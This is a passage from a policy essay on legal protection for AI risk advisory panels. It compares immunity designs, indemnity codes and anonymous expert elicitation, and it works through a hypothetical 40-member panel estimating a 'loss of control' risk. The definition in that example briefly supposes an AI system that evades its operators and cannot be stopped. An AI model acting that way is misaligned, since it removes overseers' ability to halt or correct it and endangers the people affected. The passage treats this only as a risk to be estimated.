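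Public suspicion may be the most serious drawback of legal immunity. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Readers who then learn that nobody can sue the panel's members could easily conclude that the immunity protects the donors' interests. Suspicion can also turn into pressure that immunity does not protect against. An OECD workshop report describes scientists who were abused on social media, and in some cases physically threatened, after taking part in advisory work.

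Legal protection could also widen an existing gap in accountability. As Piotrowski reported for the news site SciDev.Net, an OECD study found that groups formed to answer one policy question usually disband after delivering their report, which leaves nobody accountable for it.

### Full immunity or a conditional shield

British advisory committees already work under limited protection. Under the code of practice of the ACMD, which advises the government on drug misuse, members may be personally liable for a negligent statement that causes someone a loss. They do not have to pay out of their own pockets if they acted honestly, reasonably, in good faith and without negligence. This adds little protection, because someone who was not negligent would not normally owe damages for negligence anyway. ACAF, a committee on animal feed, uses nearly the same wording, with an exception for recklessness.

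The Food Standards Agency's *Statement of Indemnity with respect to SAC members* is wider. The agency promises to cover all liability that its scientific advisers incur through their duties, including the cost of fighting a claim, unless they acted in bad faith, recklessly or in wilful default. The indemnity therefore covers honest but careless mistakes.

However, the indemnity excludes losses caused by a member admitting responsibility for a claim. A scientist who said after a disaster that the estimate had been badly wrong might therefore lose cover. The exclusion makes sense for an insurer but doesn't suit a panel that is supposed to learn from its errors. Legal protection for an AI panel should let members correct themselves in public without losing it.

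It could also require a published method. The table compares three designs. "No" means only that ordinary law applies, and a claimant would still have to win under it.

| What the panel did | Full immunity | Good faith only | Good faith and a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its method honestly and published a figure that proved far too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misplaced a decimal point and printed 0.5% instead of 5% | Yes | Yes | No, because the figure did not come from the method |
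| Wrote that the risk "deserves attention" and gave no method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowingly published a tenth of what its members believed | Yes | No | No |

The big practical advantage of full immunity is that a court can end the case at the start. If immunity depends on good faith, a claimant can keep the case going for a while by alleging bad faith and demanding the panel's emails. Conditional immunity would therefore be less reassuring to members who fear years of litigation more than the final judgment.

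But full immunity protects the liar and the vague committee as well as the careful forecaster. Only the design with a published method gives a nervous panel a legal reason to publish a number, because only that design makes a number safer than a vague statement. It also leaves the public some redress for carelessness. To make the protection dependable, an independent reviewer could certify, on the day the report comes out, that the panel followed its method. Judges would then not have to decide that after a disaster, whereas under the Italian civil protection law they will. The danger is that members would treat the method as a checklist, and forecasters judged on their method have tended to be less accurate than those judged on results.

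For a national panel that is actually exposed to legal liability, this conditional protection is better than withholding probabilities. A national law would add little for members of the UN panel, who already have immunity that the Secretary-General can waive in cases of serious misconduct.

### Protection that needs no new law

The OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, a 2015 report that grew out of the L'Aquila convictions, described scientists as increasingly visible in policy-making and, in many cases, increasingly vulnerable. It mostly recommended making responsibilities clear. Reillon (2015), in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union*, summarises this as clarifying experts' roles so that confusion does not make scientists reluctant to take part. Sgard's preview of the report listed steps to reduce the risk of litigation: record each adviser's legal liabilities,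 write down procedures, deal with conflicts of interest, train members in communication, and separate the experts' responsibilities from those of decision-makers. The list did not include granting immunity or withholding probabilities.

Later OECD documents kept to this approach. *Scientific Advice During Crises* (2018) added that advisers need rewards, because universities in many countries give academics little credit for advising. *Providing science advice to policy makers during COVID‑19* (2020) recommended defining everyone's potential liability beforehand and stating scientific uncertainties explicitly. The advice is sensible, but it rests largely on interviews, surveys and workshops, and the OECD did not measure whether clearer rules changed what advisers wrote.

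One way for an AI panel to apply this advice is to publish its estimates as an institution, with no named author for any figure. British claimants usually sue the adviser's employer instead of the individual scientist, and institutional authorship would reinforce that habit. This works only if the institution exists, has money and keeps records. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), departments should arrange an indemnity for members from the day they are appointed. Committee staff should keep successive drafts of texts meant for publication, and the chair should make sure that the minutes reflect any unresolved disagreement among members.

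Members could also give their individual estimates anonymously. Saeri and colleagues did this with their 272 experts, in an academic study without the UN's immunity. The experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The researchers published only group results and anonymised data. Many of the experts then signed the paper as co-authors. They were evidently willing to sign a report containing explicit probabilities of catastrophe as long as nobody could tell which estimates were theirs. This is evidence against the idea that AI experts need a new law before they will publish numbers, although an official panel would attract more attention than an academic survey.

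The study also shows why the definition of the event matters. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Someone who quoted only "21.5%" would leave out both the definition and these caveats.

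A panel that follows a fixed procedure for collecting expert estimates can cite it in its defence if anyone accuses it of negligence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first makes a private estimate with an interval around it. The group then discusses the results, the experts revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the revised estimates.

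The panel could also leave policy advice to others, so that its members estimate the risk while governments decide what to do about it. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, made a related proposal before the UN panel existed. They wanted independent experts to draft the reports and include every credible position on an issue, which would also reveal how uncertain the experts were. They did not discuss liability or explicit probabilities. Under their proposal, a council of 40 member states could have added dissenting footnotes, or changed the text by a two-thirds majority. Changing the text by vote might be reasonable for a paragraph about policy, but if 27 governments voted to lower a probability, it would no longer be the experts' estimate.

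### One estimate from forty members

To see how these measures could work together, suppose a 40-member panel wants to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for situations in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Nobody could say exactly when that had happened, so the hypothetical panel chooses a narrower event: between 2027 and 2036, a civilian AI system that its operators have tried and failed to stop causes at least 10,000 deaths within 12 months.

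Before anyone gives an estimate, the panel publishes this definition and its protocol, and commits to reporting the median. The secretariat collects the estimates under code numbers. In the first round, two members answer 80% because they are counting any case in which an AI agent evades its operators, even if no one dies. After the discussion clarifies the definition, both revise their answers to 10%. The final estimates are as follows.

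| Estimate | Members |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 7 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 2% | 5 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

The 20th and 21st estimates in order of size are both 1%, so the median is 1%. The panel reports the median, the range for the middle half of members (0.5% to 5%) and the full range (0.01% to 50%). It prints the table and the method in an annex.

The members only have to agree on how to collect and report the probability, not on its value. Kent's board could have signed a table like this one, even though it could not have signed one shared probability. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal to copy parts of the climate panel's process, even argues that climate reports often favour numerical estimates because scientists can reach consensus on them.

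Committing to the median in advance matters because the same 40 estimates have a median of 1% and an average of about 4.4%. A panel that chose between the two after seeing the results could be accused of picking the more convenient figure.

The median also limits how far a few frightened members can move the result. If the member who believes 50% reports 1% instead, the median stays at 1%, while the average falls to 3.2%. If two of the members who believe 0.5% over-warn and report 5%, the median still doesn't move. If all seven do so, the median doubles to 2%. The protocol therefore protects the result against a few distorted answers, but not against a fear that most of the panel shares.

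Suppose the disaster happens in 2033. A claimant quotes the 1%, and the panel produces its definition, protocol and anonymous estimates, all dated years earlier. The claimant then points out that one member had said 50%. The panel can reply that it published that estimate and every government had the chance to read it. If the report had said only that AI "may" cause a catastrophe, the same opinion might have surfaced in a private email and looked like a warning that the panel had suppressed.

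Anonymity would be imperfect, because a member who has said 50% in interviews will be easy to identify in the table. The panel could leave the two highest and two lowest estimates out of the range, which would then run from 0.01% to 20%, but that would hide dissent that readers may want to know about. The secretariat could also destroy the list that links code numbers to names, so that neither a court nor a member's government could obtain it. Legal immunity does not protect members from an employer or a hostile ministry in this way.

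Governments would make the decisions. The $500 million safeguard was worth buying if the risk was above 0.5%, and a minister could see that 25 of the 40 members put the risk above that level, seven put it at exactly 0.5% and eight put it lower. The minister might still refuse to buy the safeguard, but would then be answerable for that choice.

If no such disaster happens by 2036, nobody will know whether 1% was a good estimate, because a decade without one is 99% likely if the true risk is 1% and still 95% likely if it is 5%. Each year, the panel could ask the same members for probabilities on questions that will soon be settled, such as whether the number of reported AI security incidents will double, and publish their scores. That would give courts and governments some evidence of how well the group estimates risks in general, though a good record on common incidents would not guarantee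 good judgment about a rare catastrophe.
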